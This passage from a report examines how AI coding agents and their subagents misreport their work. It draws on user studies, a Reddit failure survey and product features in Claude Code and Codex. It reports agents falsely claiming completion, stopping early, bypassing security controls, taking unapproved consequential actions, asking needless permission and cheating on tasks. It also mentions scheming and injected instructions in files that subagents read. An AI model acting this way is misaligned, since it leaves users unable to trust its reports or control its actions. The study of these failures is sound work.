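Other experiments also found that expressed uncertainty affects trust more than it improves decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises one in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. In another, people followed high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The effect on people's own confidence can be small. In *Enhancing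 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it wasn't.

These experiments mostly concern doubt about an answer. A disclosure such as "nobody has read `webhooks.py`" is easier to act on because the reader can see what to do next, but it can also get lost among trivial warnings. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings for people using ChatGPT and Claude, recommends putting the most consequential concerns first, limiting repetition, and letting users control how often warnings appear.

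### Commercial pressure in both directions

A customer comparing two coding agents may prefer the one that says the job is finished to the one that lists three open problems, even if their work is equally good. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes initial evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance on AI. If a developer selects models by how much users like them, the selection could favour models that conceal problems, just as a grader that marks down admissions could.

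But hidden failures hurt customers too. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites surveys in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools. Nearly half of those developers did not trust the output, and two thirds said that half-finished solutions made debugging more of a burden. In one study that *Waypoint* cites, verification took up 22.4% of session time. An agent that reliably admitted its failures could reduce that work, though a customer would have to use it for a while to learn that its reports were more reliable than a competitor's.

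In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problems he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually eliminated. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

Those forecasts run until April 2027. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. This is only one model and one kind of misbehaviour, but it suggests that newer models don't automatically behave better.

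Greenblatt expects market pressure to help most where customers can easily notice and measure the problem. A company could sell a very useful product by collecting good training data for checkable tasks, or by concentrating on results that are easy to score, without making its models any more honest about work that is hard to judge. Better supervision methods might extend the improvement to tasks on which human experts mostly agree, but not to confusing research questions on which they don't, including many in AI safety.

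The most hopeful possibility he considers is that good behaviour learned on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked. He thinks training methods that generalise this well would probably solve most of the problem if companies came to depend on them, unless models were deliberately scheming. So far, honesty training has not carried over reliably. GPT-5, for example, failed to report a broken file reader.

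### What users would want to know

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 of the posts and sorted them into 23 categories. In a small sample that the researchers also labeled themselves, 95% of the failures the model identified were correct, but it missed about a third of those they had labeled.

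They then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice, on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows the categories most relevant to self-reports:

| What the agent did | Share of failures reported on Reddit | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported actions it never took | 10.3% | More serious and harder to notice than average |
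| Stopped before the task was done | 4.5% | Seriousness 2.35 |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% | More serious and harder to notice than average |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% | Seriousness 4.24, and hard to notice |
| Asked for permission unnecessarily | 1.2% | Seriousness 1.93 |

Across all 23 categories, the failures that users considered most serious were also the ones they expected to find hardest to notice. Users seem to mind an agent that stops early much less than one that falsely says it has finished. An honest report can therefore make a failure seem less serious to the user even before anyone repairs it.

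The ratings suggest that users would most want agents to disclose false claims of completion, bypassed controls and consequential actions that nobody approved. The researchers did not ask users this directly, and even if they had, the answers might have been incomplete. When asked to recall a failure without prompting, only 36 of the 73 users described a specific one, and together their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories.

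After an agent had misrepresented something, users tended to check its work by hand. One participant had made a habit of reading the code changes "rather than trusting the agent's summary". Mittal and colleagues recommend that products provide evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays, and organise an agent's actions by the user's goals instead of in one long chronological log.

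Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and most participants were heavy users with technical jobs. Participants gave unnecessary questions a low rating after reading a single scenario. A user who gets such questions all day might rate them quite differently.

### What to settle, show and log

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system that hides most of the work until the user needs to see it. When a user asks it to plan a trip to San Francisco, for example, the orchestrator breaks the request into goals, such as a flight, a hotel and an itinerary, which the user can correct before the work starts. The display then shows progress on the main goals and keeps the individual tasks collapsed. If the flight clashes with an evening show, the system highlights the two goals, suggests repairs and pauses only the affected part of the plan.

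A separate verifier detects these problems by comparing the results with conditions that a program can check. It gives each goal a score:

*S* = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints).

Hard constraints are requirements, soft ones are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. A plan can score high even if it misses a requirement. If λ is 0.5, a plan that meets three of its four requirements and every preference scores 1.25, while one that meets every requirement but no preferences scores 1. OrchVis separately reports whether each goal has been achieved, and a product should base its warnings on that. Zhou had not yet tested the design with users, and the design does not rely on subagents to report their own failings.

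A product could use the same layers for self-reports. In the security review, the orchestrator might sort them like this:

| Treatment | Kind of disclosure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settle it and record it in the log | A problem the orchestrator can fix within its authority, or a confirmed false alarm | The scanner timed out but worked on the second attempt |
| Put it in the final answer | An unresolved problem that affects a conclusion | No one could open `webhooks.py` |
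| Interrupt the user | A decision or permission that only the user can give, or a risk of harm that can't wait | A subagent needs access to live customer data to continue |

Checking flags before they reach the user also reduces fatigue. In the example with a 5% failure rate, it would remove almost five false warnings for every four real ones. The log should keep the dismissed flags so that the developer can check whether the orchestrator was right to dismiss them. The final answer should still mention a bypassed security control, even if the result was fine, because users rated that failure as more serious than almost any other and are unlikely to discover it on their own.

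### What coding agents show now

Current products let users see subagents' work, but users usually have to look for it. In Claude Code, a subagent's row disappears from the display as soon as the subagent finishes successfully, but stays for 30 seconds if it fails. Users can still open transcripts with a command.

Claude Code does mark some unfinished work. It labels a subagent's result as partial if the subagent reaches its turn limit, and it notifies the orchestrator if a service error ends the run. Like the stop reasons described earlier, these signals show only how the run ended.

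The software also scans reports for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, because a file that the subagent read might contain instructions aimed at the orchestrator. In "auto mode", the classifier that decides which actions to allow also reviews the subagent's work and report before delivery. Anthropic presents both as security features and doesn't say that either checks whether the subagent completed its assignment.

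Codex waits for all the requested results and combines them into one response. Users can switch to a subagent's thread to inspect it, and approval requests show which thread they came from. An experimental batch mode is closer to a report form. It gives each subagent one row of a spreadsheet, can require an answer in a fixed structure, and marks the row as an error if the subagent never reports.

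OpenAI's example for this mode requires text for a file's path, risk, summary and follow-up. A subagent could mention an unfinished review in the summary, but nothing prompts it to. One additional status field, with options for "not done" and "unsure", would let a program sort the whole batch by status.

The reports that users do see leave out most of the work. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and someone reading only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Both figures were about the same whether or not the user later had to correct the agent, so a sparse report was not a sign of trouble. A useful report has to be selective, but at present the agent decides what to include.

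### Using fewer subagents

A simpler remedy is to create fewer reports by delegating less. GitHub found that the main agent in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, sometimes delegated small tasks it could have done faster itself. The subagents repeated searches or used outdated file paths while the main agent waited. GitHub changed the instructions so that the main agent handles focused work directly and delegates broad exploration or independent tasks.

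GitHub compared the two versions on real users. Tool failures per session fell by 23%, and waiting time fell by 3% to 5% in the slower sessions, with no decline in its measures of quality. This is good evidence that the old version delegated too much. GitHub did not report whether subagents' reports became more accurate, but when the main agent does a task itself, there is no subagent report to mislead it.

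As of mid-2026, Codex was even more cautious, using subagents only if the user explicitly asked for them. OpenAI recommends starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, because agents that edit code at the same time can create conflicts. Anthropic advises keeping work in the main conversation when it is a quick change, needs frequent discussion, or has several phases that share a lot of context.

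Combining subtasks does not necessarily reduce hidden failures. In the earlier example where subagents admitted 80% of their failures, there was a 58% chance that at least one of ten unflagged results was bad. With three results the chance would be 23%, but only if each was as reliable as before. If three subagents split the same 100 files, each reads about 33 instead of ten and has more opportunities to skip one. Using fewer subagents helps most when the handoff causes the failures, for example because an assignment leaves out an important decision.

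Larger assignments can also make agents less thorough. Greenblatt found that it helped when a planning agent split the work into smaller tasks, reviewed what each agent had done, and created new tasks for anything missing. This adds handoffs, but it shortens each agent's stretch of work, and his agents tended to stop early after long stretches. Garg argues that subagents are useful mainly because they keep material out of the orchestrator's context, whereas a single agent has to keep that material in its context until the end.

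For a quick fix to one file, then, a developer can avoid the problem by not delegating, but that doesn't work for the 100-file review. In the OverclaimBench delegation experiment, agents that worked alone reviewed less thoroughly, and most of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.
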